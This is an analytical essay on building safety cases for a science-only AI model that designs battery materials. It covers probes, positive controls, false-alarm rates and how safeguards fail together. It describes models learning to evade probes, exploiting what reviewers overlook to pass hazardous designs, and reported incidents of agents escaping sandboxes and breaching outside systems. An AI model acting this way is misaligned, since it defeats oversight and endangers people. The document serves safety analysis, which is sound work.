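In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat to the grandmaster's square afterwards. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. He or she had solved none of four puzzles on the concept before studying it, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

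Another concept was valuing space over material. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe a grandmaster who seemed to understand the general plan but later rejected AlphaZero's move because it let the opponent keep an extra pawn.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues say that the players may have improved partly because the first puzzles encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate this effect from learning the concepts themselves. The researchers also selected concepts that another network could learn, so we don't know how teachable the rest would be.

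Still, this is reasonable evidence that people can learn a concept that was foreign to them. It weakens the alienness claim further, but it is less encouraging for monitoring. A probe for known concepts would have missed these, and some of the best players in the world still failed about half the puzzles after studying them. Chess also has a fixed board and clear results, and a new idea in materials science may have no equivalent of either.

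The search method might be more useful to a monitor than the individual concepts. Developers could look for an internal direction that separates the plans a science-only model prefers from those it rejects. If the preferred plans were the ones that reviewers approve fastest, that would be a warning, even if nobody could say what the model's concept was.

### Why a silent probe proves little

If a probe for people finds nothing in a science-only model, the model may have no concept of people, or it may have one that the probe missed. The developers may have looked at the wrong layer or trained the probe on the wrong kind of example. The model may also represent reviewers indirectly, like the AI in Soares's story that treated them as delays in a network.

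How much a negative result tells us depends on how often the probe would succeed if the concept were there. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the concept is present, and the probe wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it is absent. If the probe finds a real concept 60% of the time, the probability that the concept is present after a negative result is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

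If the monitor finds a real concept 95% of the time, the result is 0.05. When the monitor finds nothing, we can be quite worried or fairly reassured, depending on how reliably it detects real concepts.

A model may also know something without storing it in a form that suits a linear method. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear map could take a model's internal state for any country to its state for that country's capital, and they ran the same test on other factual relations. They consistently found such a map once a relation's paired words had appeared together in training, on average, about 1,000 times for one model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for another with 6 billion, and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion.

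These numbers suggest that linear methods could miss knowledge from a small leak. If a fact about people appears once in every million tokens of human text, a model would need a billion such tokens to encounter it 1,000 times. Commonplace facts, such as people's dislike of waiting, would reach the threshold much sooner. Somewhat reassuringly, the linear maps tended to work best for facts the models also recalled well, so facts too rare for a linear method may often be ones the model recalls poorly. But the study covered only three models and simple factual relations, and linear maps sometimes formed below the thresholds.

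Merullo and colleagues could also roughly predict how often a term had appeared in training from how well linear maps worked for it, even in a model trained on different data. Developers might use this as another check for leaks, to estimate how much material about people got through their filter.

### A positive control

Chemists check a test for arsenic by running it on a sample they know contains arsenic. A monitor needs the same kind of check, called a positive control. Here the sample would be a twin of the science-only model, trained on the same data plus a known amount of text about people.

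Developers could reuse the copies they trained to test the data claim. Some made-up results, from scientific tasks where knowing about the reviewers helps, show what they would be looking for:

| Added tokens about people | Copy predicts reviewers better than simple rules | Runs that trigger the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% |
| 1 million | No | 2% |
| 10 million | No | 70% |
| 100 million | Yes | 96% |
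| 1 billion | Yes | 99% |

Here the monitor starts to respond at a tenth of the dose that makes the model good at predicting reviewers, so it gives an early warning. If its response stayed near 1% until a billion tokens, a model could learn to predict its reviewers without the monitor detecting it.

Developers would also need a copy of the model trained on the same amount of other unfamiliar material, such as descriptions of ant colonies. If the monitor responded just as strongly to that copy, it would be detecting novelty instead of people.

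The twins would help developers build the monitor as well as test it. A twin with a billion added tokens should have concepts of people that developers can use to train a probe. Because the twin shares its design and most of its data with the science-only model, the probe should transfer to that model more easily than one trained on an unrelated language model.

Training many twins from scratch would be expensive. Adding the human text near the end of training might be enough, since the thresholds Merullo and colleagues found didn't depend on when in training the words appeared together. Developers should check this on a few small models first.

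A positive control covers only the ways of learning about people that it includes. A twin that reads novels may represent reviewers quite differently from a model that worked them out from successive drafts of reports. Developers should therefore make some twins with drafts, approval records or laboratory schedules instead of ordinary text. They could then make a more limited monitoring claim:

> If the model learned about people in one of the tested ways, and above a tested dose, the monitor detects its use of that knowledge with probability at least d and flags harmless work at a rate of at most f.

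If the monitor caught all 300 of 300 independent test cases, developers could be 95% confident that d was above 99% for cases like those. Showing the 99.3% required in Barrett and colleagues' example with the same confidence would take about 430 cases without a miss.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a monitor with a high detection rate can be hard to use if harmful outputs are very rare. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the monitor catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of harmless ones. A million outputs then produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 0.01% of alarms are real.

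At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 830 hours, or more than 20 working weeks, to check the 10,000 false ones. If an update raised the false-alarm rate to 15%, as in the worst of Shire and Kim's tests, there would be about 150,000 false alarms for each real one.

A second check can help. Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, although it used the language model on fewer than 10% of inputs. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms in the example, only about 100 would remain. But this works only if the second check can interpret the material it receives. A language model could assess a design in standard chemical notation, but it would have no obvious way to assess a page of private symbols.

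Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when generating another answer takes little compute. The system could discard each flagged output and try again, so people wouldn't have to investigate every alarm. A 1% false-alarm rate would add only about 1% to the compute used. If the monitor caught 90% of harmful outputs, the rate of harmful outputs that got through would fall from one in a million to about one in ten million.

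Developers should still count the outputs they discard. With a steady false-alarm rate of 1%, a million outputs should give about 10,000 alarms, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 200 or 300. If it rose to 12,000, something would have changed, even if almost all the alarms were still false. The cause might be a new kind of scientific task, or users might have started giving the model information about people. The rise could therefore be a sign that the data claim was starting to fail, though it wouldn't identify any particular harmful output.

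## How the remaining claims combine in one safety case

A limit on human data, a bound on search and a tested monitor each leave considerable doubt. A developer might combine them so that a misleading design would have to get past all three, but this helps less if the safeguards tend to fail together.

### A model that designs battery materials

Suppose a company trains a model to propose solid electrolytes, which carry charge between a battery's electrodes. The model learns from crystal structures, laboratory measurements, simulations and formal proofs, but no prose or software. Instruments and simulators grade its answers during training.

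Engineers request a material through a form that accepts only numbers, such as an operating temperature, a maximum cost and a delivery date. The model generates 20 candidate designs, and a program picks the one with the best predicted performance. Two engineers check this design before anyone makes the material. The model's weights stay fixed during use, it keeps nothing from one request to the next, and its computer has no network connection.

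The company could make this top claim:

> In a year of use, with at most 1,000 requests, there is at most a 2% chance that the model gets a hazardous material past the engineers by using knowledge of what they overlook.

This doesn't cover hazards the engineers miss, or engineers who want to make something dangerous. The company would need separate arguments for those.

The 2% is part of the claim, and how confident we should be in the claim is a separate matter. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20, which makes us 95% confident in the forecast. A developer can make a very strong claim, such as "no risk", or a weaker one that deserves more confidence. The company's supporting claims are all of the weaker kind:

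| Claim | Evidence | Illustrative chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Limited human data: the training set contains less than a tenth of the material about people that a twin needed to predict the engineers' decisions better than simple rules | Random checks of the training set, and twins with known amounts of added material | 10% |
| Bounded search: a single draw from the final model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a hazardous design that passes the engineers' checks, and the system makes at most 20 draws per request | A slower, more thorough simulation found no such design in three million draws | 5% |
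| Tested monitor: for the kinds of leak tested, the monitor catches at least 99% of runs in which the model uses knowledge of people | The monitor caught all 300 test runs of contaminated twins | 10% |

Any one of these would be enough to support the top claim. If the first is true, the model doesn't know what the engineers overlook. If the second is true, 1,000 requests involve 20,000 draws, and 20,000 × 0.000001 gives the 2%.

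The company stops the system whenever the monitor raises an alarm, runs the thorough simulation on the flagged design, and restarts only if the design is harmless. A misleading design can then get through only if the monitor misses the first one. The chance of that is at most 1%, however many more the model would have produced.

### Multiplying the doubts

If the three claims fail independently, the chance that all of them are false is

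0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

The company could then be 99.95% confident in its top claim, although it is much less confident in each supporting claim. If the top claim had needed all three supporting claims to be true, the company's confidence would have been only 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77%. Barrett and colleagues got their 99.3% requirement from an argument in which every part was necessary. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

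But safeguards often share a weakness. A pump and its backup are not much safer than one pump if both stand in a basement that floods. Engineers call the flood a common cause of failure. Leaked human data could play the same role here. Suppose there is a 10% chance of contamination, and that contamination raises the chance of failure to 50% for both the search bound and the monitor. The chance that all three claims are false becomes

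0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

which is fifty times higher. Even this assumes that the search bound and the monitor fail independently in a contaminated model. If they always failed together, the figure would be 0.05.

Measuring each safeguard separately, even accurately, doesn't solve the problem. If the 5% and 10% failure rates apply to clean models, the overall failure rates are 9.5% for the search bound and 14% for the monitor. Multiplying these two rates together and by the 10% chance of contamination gives about 0.0013, which is still 19 times too low.

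If the training data is clean, the first claim is true and the argument succeeds even if the other two claims fail. So improving the monitor only on clean models leaves the 0.025 unchanged. Cutting its failure rate on contaminated models from 50% to 10% lowers the 0.025 to 0.005. The company should therefore test the search bound and the monitor on the same contaminated twins, and count how often both fail.

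### How one leak defeats three safeguards

The company's old approval records could get into the training set because they contain only numbers and the filter looks for text about people. These records might show that engineers skip a slow safety test when the delivery date is close. A model that learns to predict which designs appear in them may then propose materials that would fail the skipped test, but only for urgent requests.

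The search bound could then be badly wrong. If the developers tested only requests with ordinary delivery dates, three million draws might contain no hazardous design that passes the engineers' checks, even if urgent requests in real use would regularly produce such designs.

The monitor could fail for a different reason. Developers set its threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary work. If the model already uses its knowledge of the engineers in that work, those runs help set the threshold, so the monitor treats them as normal. The twins might not reveal this unless some of them had also learned from approval records.

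The engineers' own review also becomes less useful, since the model's flaws now tend to be the ones they overlook.

Probes tend to find frequent concepts more easily, so a larger leak doesn't always make the monitor more likely to fail. The 50% failure rate may be too high for a leak of thousands of novels and too low for a few megabytes of approval records.

### Where the safeguards conflict

People who oversee a model's training can correct its reasoning, but their feedback also teaches the model about people, as Shah conceded to Garrabrant. Garrabrant argued that oversight exposes the model to much of the richness of being human, even if the task avoids it.

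Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up, but add perhaps 1% in a system for sales or marketing. If that is roughly right, this kind of oversight reduces a science-only model's ignorance of humans much more than an ordinary model's. Developers can instead ask people to judge only results, or use an automatic grader, but Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this defeats much of the purpose of oversight. The battery company has accepted this drawback.

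Training can also make the monitor unreliable. If developers penalise the model whenever a probe responds, it may learn to avoid triggering the probe while still thinking about people. In its guidelines, OpenAI similarly recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Developers can easily expose that reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of some training runs where this happened. The battery company would need records showing that probe scores never affected the model's rewards.

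Strict filtering creates another conflict, because it removes the language a model would need to write readable reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI combines probes with reviewer models, which examine a model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents, which can read the full transcript. The battery company could use probes in much the same way, but its model writes nothing that the reviewers or agents could easily follow.

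The company could add English prose to the training data to make the reasoning readable. Suppose this raised the chance of contamination from 10% to 60%, but cut the monitor's failure rate on contaminated models from 50% to 5%. The chance that all three claims are false would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015, down from 0.025. If the monitor's failure rate fell only to 10%, the chance would instead rise to 0.03.

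So giving up some of the model's ignorance could strengthen the overall case if readable reasoning improved the monitor enough. In this example, the monitor would have to miss fewer than about 8% of cases. Nobody appears to have measured the miss rate for a science-only model. Shah would presumably expect the trade to be worth making more often than Garrabrant would.

### Isolation needs its own evidence

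All of this assumes that the model has no network connection and receives only numbers from the form. Events in 2026 suggest that developers shouldn't take such assumptions for granted.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model had published its results on a public website, despite a sandbox meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so testing the sandbox with them would have suggested that it worked. In another incident that month, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training.

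The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

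The battery model has no tools and has never seen software, so it is much less likely to break out than these systems, which were capable agents that could keep trying. People are more likely to break its isolation. An engineer might ask for a comments box on the form, or a contractor might connect the system to the purchasing department's computers so that orders go out automatically.

The company should therefore inspect every connection, try to get text through the form, and check regularly that nobody has changed either. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research systems, and the battery company could similarly have a general model much more capable than its own try to escape a test copy of its system. If that model can't get out, we can be more confident that the battery model won't.

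Suppose the assessor still has 5% doubt about isolation and assumes, as a worst case, that a failure there would defeat all three supporting claims. The total doubt becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.025) ≈ 0.074

Confidence in the top claim is now below 93%. Even perfect safeguards inside the system couldn't raise it above 95% without better evidence of isolation.

### What an assessor would ask for

Cars and aircraft software have standards that help developers decide how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so an assessor of the battery model would have to judge whether 93% was acceptable.

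She would probably ask first when the company wrote its safety case. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves decisions the developers have already made. In established safety engineering, developers identify hazards first and maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system. The battery company should have listed leaks through approval records as a hazard before it collected any data.

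AI developers have begun to move in this direction. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

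The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not how developers deploy a finished model. OpenAI's recommendations include tamper-proof records of what agents did and a monitor that can pause a run automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would greatly improve on current practice.

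For the battery model, the assessor would want similar records linking each test to the exact version of the weights. She would also want the pass marks and proof that the company chose them before the tests, because a company that sets them afterwards can pass almost any test. A forum post titled *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises OpenAI for judging its safeguards adequate by a standard it had never published.

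Evidence about the monitor should include how quickly it responds. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The replay is useful evidence, but OpenAI already knew about that incident when it improved the system. The September escape is better evidence because it was new. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Making a new battery material takes much longer than that, so the battery company might reasonably accept a slower alarm if nobody could start production before the check finished.

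The assessor should also bring in outsiders to look for reasons the case is wrong, which Barrett and colleagues call defeaters. They suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the case, and how much work they would take to resolve. By these criteria, the claim that contamination also defeats the monitor should rank near the top.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities by having several language models act as a panel of experts. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text may all miss the same problem. The assessor should check how the total changes if the 50% failure rates are really 80%. In that case, 0.025 becomes 0.064, and the total doubt, including isolation, rises from about 7% to 11%.

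OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers:

- training didn't encourage it,
- strong tests don't bring it out,
- models haven't attempted it during internal use, and
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

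An assessor could ask for the same four in the battery case, but the last would need to refer to probes instead of readable reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The battery company's assessor should insist on at least that much freedom.

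She would also need to know how capable a model the case covers, since Shah expects ignorance to protect less as systems become more capable. OpenAI published a proposal on 30 November that offers one way to set a limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring, before they build more powerful systems. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The battery company could measure how well its model predicts new crystal structures and measurements, and apply its safety case only up to a stated score.

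### When to reopen the case

Lee and colleagues point out that further training, added software or a new setting can change an AI system's risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework requires the company to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. The company must also check at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

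The battery company should reopen its case after any of these events:

- New data or further training, even on permitted scientific data. The company would have to repeat all the tests, because the old ones describe different weights.
- A new kind of input, such as a comments box or an attached report.
- Access to tools, a network or other programs. This could break the isolation and let the system make many more than 20 draws.
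- More inference compute. Going from 20 draws per request to 200 would raise the bound in the top claim from 2% to 20%.
- New engineers or a new review procedure. The three million test draws showed only that hazardous designs rarely passed the old checks.
- A change to the monitor, or an unexplained rise in its alarm rate.
- A prediction score above the stated limit.
- A discovery elsewhere, such as a similar system escaping or a better method for finding concepts in a model.

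The company should decide in advance what happens to the system in the meantime. After an update, engineers could usually go back to the last version that passed. But if the company has found approval records in the original training data, the older version probably learned from them too, and the company should stop using both versions.
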